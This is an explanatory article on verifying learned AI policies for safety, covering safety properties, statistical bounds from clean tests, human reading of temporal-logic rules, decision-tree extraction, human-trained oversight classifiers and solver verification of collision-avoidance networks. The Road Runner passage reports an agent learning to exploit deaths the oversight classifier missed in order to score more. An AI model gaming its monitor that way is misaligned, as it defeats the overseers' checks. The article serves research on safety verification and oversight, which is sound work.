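# Checking learned policies for safety: human inspection and AI-assisted search for unsafe behaviour

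## What it means to check a learned policy

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Programmers write some policies by hand, but a *learned policy* comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's behaviour scores well. This is often done by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good outcomes). People usually cannot work out the resulting policy by reading the numbers. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that such networks can behave unsafely under rare conditions, and that testing alone cannot rule this out. Checking a learned policy for safety means finding out whether it ever does something it must not do. People can sometimes do this themselves. Where they cannot, one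 proposal is to have a second AI search for a violation, which people can then confirm.

The definitions in this section use the example of a robot that delivers parcels in an office building and must never enter a stairwell. *Prototypical Applications*, part of an AI textbook, describes a similar robot and the difficulties it faces, including slipping wheels, pets in its way, and children who may try to trick it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems, lists a similar accident in which a shopping-mall robot fell off an escalator and knocked down passengers.

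### Properties and specifications

A *safety property* is a statement of what the system must never do, or must always do, under stated conditions. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal version for computer programs, in which a safety property forbids some "bad thing" that is irremediable and happens at an identifiable point in the run. Entering the stairwell meets both conditions, because nothing the robot does later undoes it and a recording would have a first frame in which a wheel is over the line. "The parcel eventually arrives" is a liveness property, because however late the parcel is, it may still come. A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies the safety property but never delivers the parcel.

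A *specification* is the safety property stated precisely enough for a person or a program to test a policy against it. "Never enter a stairwell" is not precise enough, because it is unclear whether one front wheel over the threshold counts as entering, or whether the property applies while a technician is steering.

Marzari and colleagues work through a navigation task similar to the delivery robot's. A network takes in lidar readings (distances measured by laser) and the position of the goal, and it scores three actions: forward, left and right. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the network must not choose forward, even if the readings are slightly off. In the specification, the set X contains every reading within a small error of the true one, and the set Y contains every output that gives forward the top score. The policy f violates the specification if f(x) is in Y for some x in X.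 If the obstacle is replaced with the stairwell door, the specification covers one of the delivery robot's decisions.

The first form does not cover a whole delivery. The survey's second form does, by requiring that no run from any starting position in a given set ever reaches a forbidden state. A policy may pass the first check at every step while small errors accumulate and the robot still ends up on the stairs. The second form also takes more work, since somebody has to describe the building as well as the policy. RoboStar's *Internal Mail Delivery Robot*, a model from the University of York, gives an idea of that work. It has one component for the robot's movements, one for its battery and one for its tasks, and it comes with a map of the workplace.

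A robot can end up in a stairwell through no fault of its policy, for example if two students carry it there. *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016), an essay on failures too bad to allow even once, counts a course of events as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were ones it should have been able to handle. A commenter on the essay explains that some condition like this is necessary because, if the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, no policy is safe and the question is uninteresting.

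### One bad run against every possible run

A *counterexample* is a concrete input or course of events in which the policy violates the safety property. One is enough to show that the policy is unsafe. For the kind of property that Alpern and Schneider define, a counterexample is also finite, because the bad thing happens at some point and the recording can stop there. Someone can check it without understanding the network or knowing how the case was found, by putting the robot at the same spot with the same readings, letting it run, and watching the door.

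Calling a policy safe is a claim about every situation that the specification covers. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing ordinary software can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, since somebody can try them all. This exception does not help the robot much. A lidar with twenty beams, each reporting one of a hundred distances, has 10⁴⁰ possible readings. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 10²³ years, and would check only single decisions, without covering sequences of readings over time.

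The alternative to trying everything is a *certificate*, a checkable proof that no counterexample exists under the stated assumptions. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rest on an invariance argument, which uses a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad thing. For the robot, the condition might be "the distance to the stairwell line always exceeds the stopping distance". If it holds at the charger and no action the policy can take breaks it, the robot never enters the stairwell. Proving this doesn't require listing the deliveries.

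It is hard to prove that no action a neural network policy can take is unsafe. Solvers, programs that search for a violating input or prove that none exists, have done this for small networks that steer aircraft away from collisions. According to Marzari and colleagues, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case, and existing methods struggle to scale to transformers, the design behind current language models.

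A search can end with a counterexample, a certificate, or neither. It ends with neither if, for example, a tester has only watched a thousand good deliveries. The same is true if a solver runs out of time, or computes bounds on the network's behaviour that are too loose to give an answer. None of these results shows that the policy is safe, though it is very tempting to read them that way.

Christiano's essay gives an early and clear version of the idea that a second AI could search for unsafe behaviour. In principle, one could run a system in every possible environment and train it not to repeat any catastrophic behaviour, but there are so many environments that the search would be exponential. Christiano replaces this search with a game between the system, A, and an *auxiliary AI*, B, whose task is to find and show violations by A. They take turns, with B acting as the environment, and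 B wins if the resulting record is catastrophic. Each of B's wins is added to A's training data, and A is used in the real world only after B has failed in a whole series of games. The hope is that if B cannot bring about a catastrophe, the real environment cannot either. Christiano sees serious problems with the approach and does not expect it to work on its own. Its value also depends heavily on how strongly B's failure to find a violation suggests that A is safe.

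### What a clean record is worth

In the simplest case, a tester draws deliveries at random. Suppose the robot enters a stairwell on a fraction p of them. The chance that n independent deliveries all avoid stairwells is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. If p were any higher, n deliveries without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended 3/n, for n above 30, to surgeons who report a series of operations without a complication.

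After 3,000 clean deliveries, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in a thousand. Forty robots making seventy deliveries a day each would make a million in a year, and at that rate they would drive into the stairwell about 1,000 times. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts: 29 clean trials put the rate below 0.1, 299 put it below 0.01, and 2,995 put it below 0.001. Lowering the bound by another factor of ten takes ten times as many trials, so reaching one in a million takes about three million.

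The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A robot that could never enter a stairwell would produce the same 3,000 clean runs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics article, warns that using such a bound as a cautious estimate in later predictions or decisions may backfire, and advises using whatever else is known about the risk. For example, someone who has seen the robot's cliff sensor and knows how often such sensors fail has better information than 3/n.

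The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble actual use. Three thousand trips down one corridor with the stairwell door shut are closer to one test than to three thousand, and they provide little information about what happens when the door is open. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, reports such a result well. The test produced no false admissions among 20 components. The protocol gives an upper limit of 0.139 on the false admission rate and adds that this limit guarantees nothing for kinds of component that were not tested.

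Clean results are still strong evidence against common harms, but they are weaker evidence against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a company laboratory, calculates how much they should change a reader's belief. For example, if a model gives harmful answers to either one prompt in 100 or one in 200, getting none from 520 test prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers those odds by less than a quarter. Kaur also argues that no number of clean results can establish that a model never does something, though one reproduced failure is enough to disprove it.

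A good search procedure can provide more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, with invented figures, a search procedure provokes harm in 90% of attempts on a risky system and 10% on an acceptable one, so a single failed attempt divides the odds that the system is risky by nine. A fixed list whose prompts provoke harm once in a thousand tries on the risky system, and half as often on the acceptable one, would need roughly 4,400 failed prompts to reduce the odds as much. This is the best statistical argument for using an auxiliary AI, but it depends on knowing the 90% figure, which requires testing the searcher on systems with known flaws. A high success rate is not enough, because a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of system provides no evidence when it fails.

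### When people can check for themselves

Sometimes no search is necessary. Suppose the robot's whole policy were "If the floor sensor reports a drop within 40 centimetres, stop; otherwise follow the marked route." A building manager could check this in a few minutes because the policy is short enough to read, its terms have known meanings, and there is a stated property to check it against. The check also depends on the manager having time to do it and being able to foresee the policy's consequences, which here requires only the robot's stopping distance and some trust in the sensor.

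Each of these can fail while the others hold. Every rule in a policy of ten thousand such rules may be clear, but nobody will read them all carefully. A small network might fit on two printed pages, but the reader still wouldn't know what its 312th number represents. Without a stated property to check, a reviewer can say only that the policy looks sensible, and "Turn left at the copier" looks sensible to a reviewer who doesn't know that the door behind the copier is open on Fridays.

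Christiano's main doubts are whether a reviewer can foresee harm and whether there is time to ask one. The system he describes cannot wait for a reviewer to approve its actions while it is running. Before deployment, a human may be able to judge a weak system, but a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look harmless. He therefore proposes a judge that combines people and AI and is more competent than the system being judged. This problem also means that counterexamples are not always easy to verify. Verification is easy when the violation is a robot on the stairs, but much harder when seeing the harm takes more expertise than the judge has.

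The checks discussed so far apply to a whole policy, and only a verdict on the whole policy covers situations that have not come up yet. A reviewer can instead approve a single proposed action ("go forward now"), but that approval covers only that moment. Checking every action this way may be impractical even for a machine. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a case in which a detector of catastrophes is practical to run during training but would take too much computation to filter all of the model's later outputs.

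A single answer from a language model, such as a proof or a piece of code, is often easier to judge than the policy that produced it, because the reviewer can examine the answer without examining the network. Much of the research on AI-assisted checking focuses on individual answers, including debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, and constitutional AI, a training scheme in which a model criticises and ranks answers by written principles. However, a sound answer counts as only one passed test of the policy.

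A record of past behaviour shows what happened, but it can mislead about why. The AI Incident Database has a timed account of a Starship delivery robot among a group of skaters. The robot falls into a planter at 0:36, a skater pulls it out at 1:14, it sets off again at 2:03, and it goes down a flight of stairs at 2:40. The writer of the account thinks a person was probably steering the robot by remote control from 2:03. If so, the recording is not a counterexample to the policy, even though it appears to show the forbidden event.

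### Three things called proof

The word "proof" has at least two meanings in this field. It can mean a formal derivation, such as the invariance argument above or a solver's certificate. A formal derivation covers every case within its assumptions, and another program can recheck it line by line, but its conclusion may not hold in practice if an assumption is false, for instance if the wheels slip further than the model of the building allows. "Proof" that a policy is unsafe means a counterexample that someone has replayed and confirmed. This shows conclusively that the policy is unsafe in one situation, but doesn't show whether it is safe in others.

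The third sense is the one lawyers use, an argument that convinces a *judge*. Here the judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether the evidence is good enough. Such an argument can cover questions that nobody knows how to formalise, such as whether a plan is reckless, but it can also convince the judge of something false. We can only learn how often that happens by studying judges, not by proving theorems about the policy.

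Five questions distinguish methods of checking: what is checked (the whole policy, an action, an answer or a record), who searches for the violation, what counts as evidence, who checks the evidence, and what follows when the search finds nothing. The 3,000 test deliveries check the whole policy, in one building. Nobody searches for a violation, because the deliveries come up at random. The evidence would be footage of a wheel over the line, which any employee could check. If there is no such footage, the building's owner has an upper bound of one failure in a thousand deliveries, which holds as long as the doors, the floors and the people stay roughly as they were.

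## Small policies that people read or watch

A building manager can check a two-line policy for the delivery robot in a few minutes. Researchers often assume that people can also check larger policies if the rules are readable. For example, *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recommends signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing behaviour over time, partly because its expressions are easy to put into natural language. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret rules in temporal logic. None had tested this on anyone but the authors. Siu and colleagues then ran their own test.

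### Reading rules in temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) combines "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) with operators for time. G, for "globally", means a condition holds throughout a time window, and F, for "finally", means it holds at least once in the window. For the delivery robot, G[0,600](distance to stairwell > 1) would mean that the robot stays more than a metre from the stairwell for ten minutes. With F in place of G, the robot would only have to be more than a metre away at some point in those ten minutes, so it could satisfy the formula and still fall down the stairs.

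Siu and colleagues quote the following formula from another team's work as a simple case:

(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where φ₁ = G[470,491](z < 1.69), φ₂ = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31) and φ₃ = F[473,491](y < 10.54)

The formula can be satisfied in two ways. Either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v_y stays at 3.31 or more from time 473 to 490, or z reaches 1.69 at least once between 470 and 491 and y is below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. ¬φ₁ is easy to mistranslate, because "not always below 1.69" doesn't mean "always above 1.69". Even a correct translation doesn't show whether a vehicle that obeys the formula is safe.

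The experiment asked people that kind of question about a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. A set of STL rules limited blue's plans, so the rules served as the policy, and the property to check was that blue always wins. Participants saw a starting position and a set of rules, then chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the rules wins, no plan can satisfy them, or some plan satisfies them and loses. For example, if the only rule were "reach the flag within 20 steps and be home within 40", it would be invalid, because blue could follow it and win but could also follow it and run into a red player.

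Sixty-two people took part, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems). Each participant judged 30 cases. The rules came in three formats: the raw formula, indented text with English words in place of symbols, and a decision tree (a chart of yes/no questions).

On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

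Participants tended to prefer the text version, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. Participants were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Mistaking invalid rules for valid ones is the worst kind of error in a safety check, because it lets through policies that can fail.

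People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but their scores varied a lot. They were also very confident, and about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct.

Siu and colleagues don't apply the 45% figure directly to real robots, because the task was new to everyone and experts in formal methods don't often check rules by hand. Longer rules would probably make real systems harder to check, since the rules in the study had only 17 to 49 symbols and most mobile robots would need more.

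### Practice with example runs

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them work through more examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people and a similar game, in which blue had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten sets of rules, this time only as valid or invalid.

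A control group only had to answer. Two other groups used active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed the rules before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software also rejected any path that broke the rules.

The control group got 62% right, the group that drew paths without feedback 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback 67%. These differences weren't statistically significant. The overall figure was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. That is higher than the 45% in the earlier study, but not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The groups that drew paths spent about twice as long as the control group, averaging 36 and 40 minutes against 20, with no clear gain in accuracy.

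When the rules were invalid, the paths participants drew with wrong answers obeyed the rules more often than the paths drawn with right answers. The participants who answered wrongly probably understood the rules well enough to draw three winning paths, then took those paths as proof that no losing path existed. Three winning paths drawn at random would give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the failure rate, but these participants had picked their paths because the paths won, so even that bound doesn't apply.

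In the follow-up, whether the rules were valid had no significant effect, so the study doesn't clearly replicate the earlier bias towards approval. Only seven participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

One participant described a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which amounts to searching for a counterexample. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do part of this work by showing people edge cases in which the robot follows the rules but does something its owner doesn't want.

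People now also have to check rules that AI systems write. According to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), engineers use language models to translate requirements into STL, but the models make errors and need accurate human supervision. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for programs that contained mistakes. Some of these specifications let the faulty program pass verification, more often because the faulty code had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) found that models were useful for flagging specifications that people should look at, but weren't reliable enough to make the final decision.

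### A tree with four leaves

A decision tree can also serve as the policy itself. Each question in the tree is about a sensor reading, and the answers lead to a leaf that gives an action. The table shows a small tree for the delivery robot. The property to check is that the robot never moves forward when there is a drop within 40 centimetres.

| Leaf | Distance to drop | Second question | Action | Violation? |
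|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 60 cm | speed above 0.5 m/s | brake | no |
| 2 | under 60 cm | speed 0.5 m/s or less | creep forward | yes, for example at 10 cm |
| 3 | 60 cm or more | obstacle ahead | turn left | no |
| 4 | 60 cm or more | no obstacle ahead | drive forward | no |

In the counterexample at leaf 2, the drop is 10 centimetres away and the robot, moving at 0.3 metres per second, creeps forward. Changing the action at leaf 2 to "stop" fixes this. The four checks then form a proof, because every possible reading leads to exactly one leaf. However, the proof covers only single decisions, so a robot that reaches leaf 4 at high speed may still roll over the edge after it starts to brake.

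A decision tree with k yes/no questions on every path has 2ᵏ leaves, so ten questions give 1,024 leaves and sixteen give 65,536. At a minute per leaf, one person could check the ten-question tree in about 17 hours, but the sixteen-question tree would take about 27 40-hour weeks. Real trees are often lopsided and have fewer leaves, but each leaf at the bottom of a deep tree still has a long list of conditions.

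*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that a computer can always list the rules that led to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. One remedy is to prune the tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that pruning can shrink a policy without immediately reducing reward, though performance suffers once the tree becomes too small. It uses the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability, and notes that only studies with people can show whether this is a good measure.

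### Copying a network into a tree

It is hard to train a good tree directly by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a neural network first and then copy its behaviour into a tree. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Let a policy play the game and record the situations it meets. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
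2. Label each situation with the action that the network would choose there.
3. Draw a sample from all the situations so far, favouring those in which a wrong action would be most costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample and go back to step 1. After the last round, keep the tree that does best.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would rarely reach. Giving more weight to situations where a mistake does the most harm keeps the tree small. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a perfect player with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), while an older method without this weighting needed 7,967.

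Bastani and colleagues also built a simpler version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, and extracted a tree with 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves. The tree played perfectly in their tests, but a solver then found a way for it to lose. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. They examined this counterexample, found a region where the tree chose a bad action, and corrected it by adding one question at the top of the tree. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses, assuming that the ball keeps a minimum vertical speed. The proof relies on the invariant that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps.

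A person could read 16 leaves in 15 minutes but would probably still miss the flaw, because it appears only when the rules act one after another over many steps.

The other proofs in the study cover less. A tree with only two leaves was enough for cart-pole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. The proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten time steps and uses simplified physics. For the real Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of how the game works, so they could check only whether small changes in the readings would change the tree's action, and they did this at five random positions. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes, and they report its score but no safety proof.

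A proof about the tree also does not apply to the network. The original network did not have the flaw near the edge of the screen, and Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. Anyone who wants the proof's guarantee has to use the tree instead of the network.

A tree that usually agrees with the network may still play much worse. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied a network that plays LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Their tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0% of situations but earned only 45.6% of the network's score. Another copy, based on logistic regression, agreed less often (73.0%) but earned 198.4% of the network's score. Bastani and colleagues show how this can happen with an artificial example, in which a copy makes the best choice in every situation but one and earns nothing, because its score depends entirely on that choice.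 A high rate of agreement is similarly weak evidence of safety, since the few disagreements may be the dangerous ones.

Readers may also not know what the questions in a tree mean. To copy policies for Atari games, Qian and colleagues first use a network to reduce the screen to 16 numbers. The first question in one of their trees for MsPacman is whether the thirteenth number is at most 0.81. A reader can follow the answers to "action 7" without knowing what the thirteenth number measures.

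Qian and colleagues also designed a study in which 50 people look at a game position and work out which action the tree would choose. This tests whether someone can follow one path through the tree, but a safety check has to cover every path. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of how several agents divide up their tasks. Its 20 participants answered questions about the agents' coordination better with these summaries than with an existing method. Such summaries may help people understand normal behaviour, but they can easily leave out a rare violation.

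### Watching instead of reading

Someone who can't predict what a policy will do may still recognise a bad action just before it happens. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on three Atari games, choosing one type of event in each to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Changing the action at the last moment could prevent any of these, so the person overseeing the policy didn't need to be good at the game.

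The procedure had three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game while a reinforcement learning agent learned to play. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
2. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier, which they call the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little.
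3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the agent went on learning at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001, which is still about a thousand deaths in a run of ten million frames.

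The Pong result is stronger than a clean record alone, because Saunders and colleagues also tested the Blocker on an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it stopped every attempt. They also found that the Blocker had to stay on, because agents that only received penalties never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the network periodically forgot what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A check of a policy that is still learning may therefore soon be out of date.

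The first attempt at Road Runner failed. Dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second, so the agent could score more by finding deaths that the Blocker missed. Deaths were rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, its pursuer. The Blocker's training data probably contained too few similar situations for it to recognise the danger, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight. Only after this failure did Saunders and colleagues carefully check the labels on the 20,000 training frames. They spent 20 minutes correcting errors and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20, so the wrong human labels were partly responsible for the failure.

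The larger problem is time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 2,700 hours, or 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms in which the player can fall off ledges, they estimate at least a year of watching, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms.

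The formula implies that watching becomes less efficient as a policy becomes safer, because the watcher sees fewer of the events that matter. One remedy Saunders and colleagues propose is to use agents that seek out catastrophes early on, which would lower ρ. This is close to Christiano's idea of an auxiliary AI. Another is to call the person only when danger is near, but then the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) studies such alerts under more realistic conditions, in which 20 people supervise an exploring robot while also checking the labels it gives to objects.

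People can also inspect a plan before an AI system carries it out. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with a language model agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Depending on the condition, participants could edit the agent's plan, oversee each step, or both. Their involvement corrected some errors and could improve the results, but it didn't lead them to trust right outcomes and distrust wrong ones. The researchers think that plausible but wrong plans may have misled people. In some tasks, people's edits made the plan worse.

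### Which conditions failed

In the STL experiments, most of the conditions for direct inspection held. The rules were short, their terms were defined, and participants knew exactly what property to check. But participants couldn't foresee everything the rules allowed. Lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since the groups that spent twice as long did no better. People would probably have the same difficulty with the 31-node Pong tree, and plausible plans seem to have caused it in the study by He and colleagues.

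The tree for the running robot was too long to read, and the MsPacman tree tested numbers whose meaning wasn't known. In the Atari experiments, people could see a catastrophe coming, but they didn't have enough time to watch for all of them. The Road Runner experiment also showed that people can make mistakes in their judgements, which a classifier then learns.

People seem to do better when they only have to judge a single run. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers decided whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula in a related logic. These participants were right more often than those in the capture-the-flag study, although they had training in the logic and only two answers to choose from. In *SafeStage* (2026), reviewers watched 240 videos of simulated robots, each with its safety requirement, and labelled them safe or unsafe. An automatic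 evaluator flagged 98.77% of the runs that the reviewers called unsafe, and the reviewers agreed with 95.81% of its flags. People can still miss a brief contact or a slightly too narrow gap, because these are hard to see on video.

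## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks checked by a solver

The solver that found the flaw in the Pong tree worked on a policy with 31 nodes. Much of the research on such solvers uses a harder case, a set of 45 neural networks that produce advice on when an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft. The networks are an early prototype for ACAS Xu. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that ACAS Xu kept its policy in a lookup table that matched sensor readings with advice and took up more than 2 gigabytes. This was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes.

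People can't read the policy in these networks, but they can state what the networks must not do, such as indicate that the way is clear when another aircraft is flying straight at the plane. A program can then search for violations.

### The networks and one of their properties

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is the best. One is "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. The other four are weak and strong turns to the left and right, at 1.5 and 3 degrees per second.

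Each network has six layers between its inputs and outputs, with 300 ReLUs in total. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The system chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds).

Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all had ended without a failure, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate below one in 500,000. Simulations also leave gaps between the points they test, where a network may behave differently.

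Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. One of them covers every input that meets these conditions, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder, θ is its direction and ψ is its heading relative to the aircraft's own. For all these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This means the network must never report that the way is clear when a fast intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead of a fast aircraft and flying almost straight at it.

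### Bounding and splitting

A solver checks the whole region at once instead of trying points in it. The usual method is called branch and bound:

1. Negate the property. The solver now looks for an input in the region that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score.
2. Write the network as constraints. Apart from the ReLUs, a network like this only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so linear equations describe it exactly. Each ReLU has two cases: either its input is negative and its output is zero, or its output equals its input. Both cases are linear too.
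3. Compute bounds. The ranges of the inputs limit the values that each unit can take, and these limit the outputs. If the bounds exclude a violation, the region is safe.
4. Split. If the bounds are too loose, divide the region into smaller ones, or consider the two cases of a ReLU separately, and return to step 3 for each part.
5. Stop on finding a counterexample, or on excluding every part, which completes a proof.

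A toy network with one input x, between 0 and 1, shows how this works:

y = a + b, where a = ReLU(2x − 1) and b = ReLU(1 − 2x)

To check that y never exceeds 1, the solver searches for an x with y > 1. Over the whole range, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so a is at most 1. The same bound holds for b. Adding these bounds gives only y ≤ 2, which doesn't rule out a violation. The bound is loose because a and b can't both be 1 for the same x: a reaches 1 only at x = 1, and b only at x = 0.

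The solver therefore splits the range at x = 0.5. In the lower half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so a is 0 and y = 1 − 2x, which is at most 1. In the upper half, b is 0 and y = 2x − 1, which is also at most 1. This proves the property for every x between 0 and 1. If the solver had split at 0.4 instead, the bound for the upper part would still be 1.2, and it would have to split again.

If the property were y ≤ 0.8, the same search would find a counterexample. In the upper half, y = 2x − 1 exceeds 0.8 whenever x is above 0.9. The solver might return x = 0.95, and anyone can check that this gives y = 0.9.

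Each ReLU has two cases, so 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, therefore delays splitting ReLUs into cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily allows a mismatch between a ReLU's input and output, repairs mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex answered each of eight simple test questions within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered only three within four hours.

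### What Reluplex found

The table lists the ten properties in simplified form. Some apply to only one network, because they describe a particular situation.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
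| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
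| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 6 |

In total, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples and left five checks unfinished, in about ten days of computing time. Checking Property 3, the head-on approach, took an average of 11 minutes per network.

A solver can show that a violation exists, but people still have to decide whether it is a fault. Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so a network that has just advised a turn may score "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. Unlike the participants who misread temporal logic, Katz and colleagues understood their rule, but it was stricter than it needed to be.

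The violation of property 8 was a fault. The property covers a fast intruder behind the aircraft and to its right, flying in almost the same direction, with 100 seconds left before the two lose their vertical separation. The previous advice was a weak left turn. The network should either repeat that advice or report that the way is clear, but Reluplex found an input for which it does neither. The network's advice for that input also differs from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues say that retraining will address it. Retraining changes the numbers in the network, so any earlier proof would not apply to the retrained network.

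Checking this counterexample takes one run of the network, but the proofs are much harder to check. Property 1 alone took 1.5 million splits, and Reluplex did not record the steps of its proofs for another program to recheck. Its proofs were therefore not yet certificates in the sense used here, and anyone who relies on them has to trust the solver.

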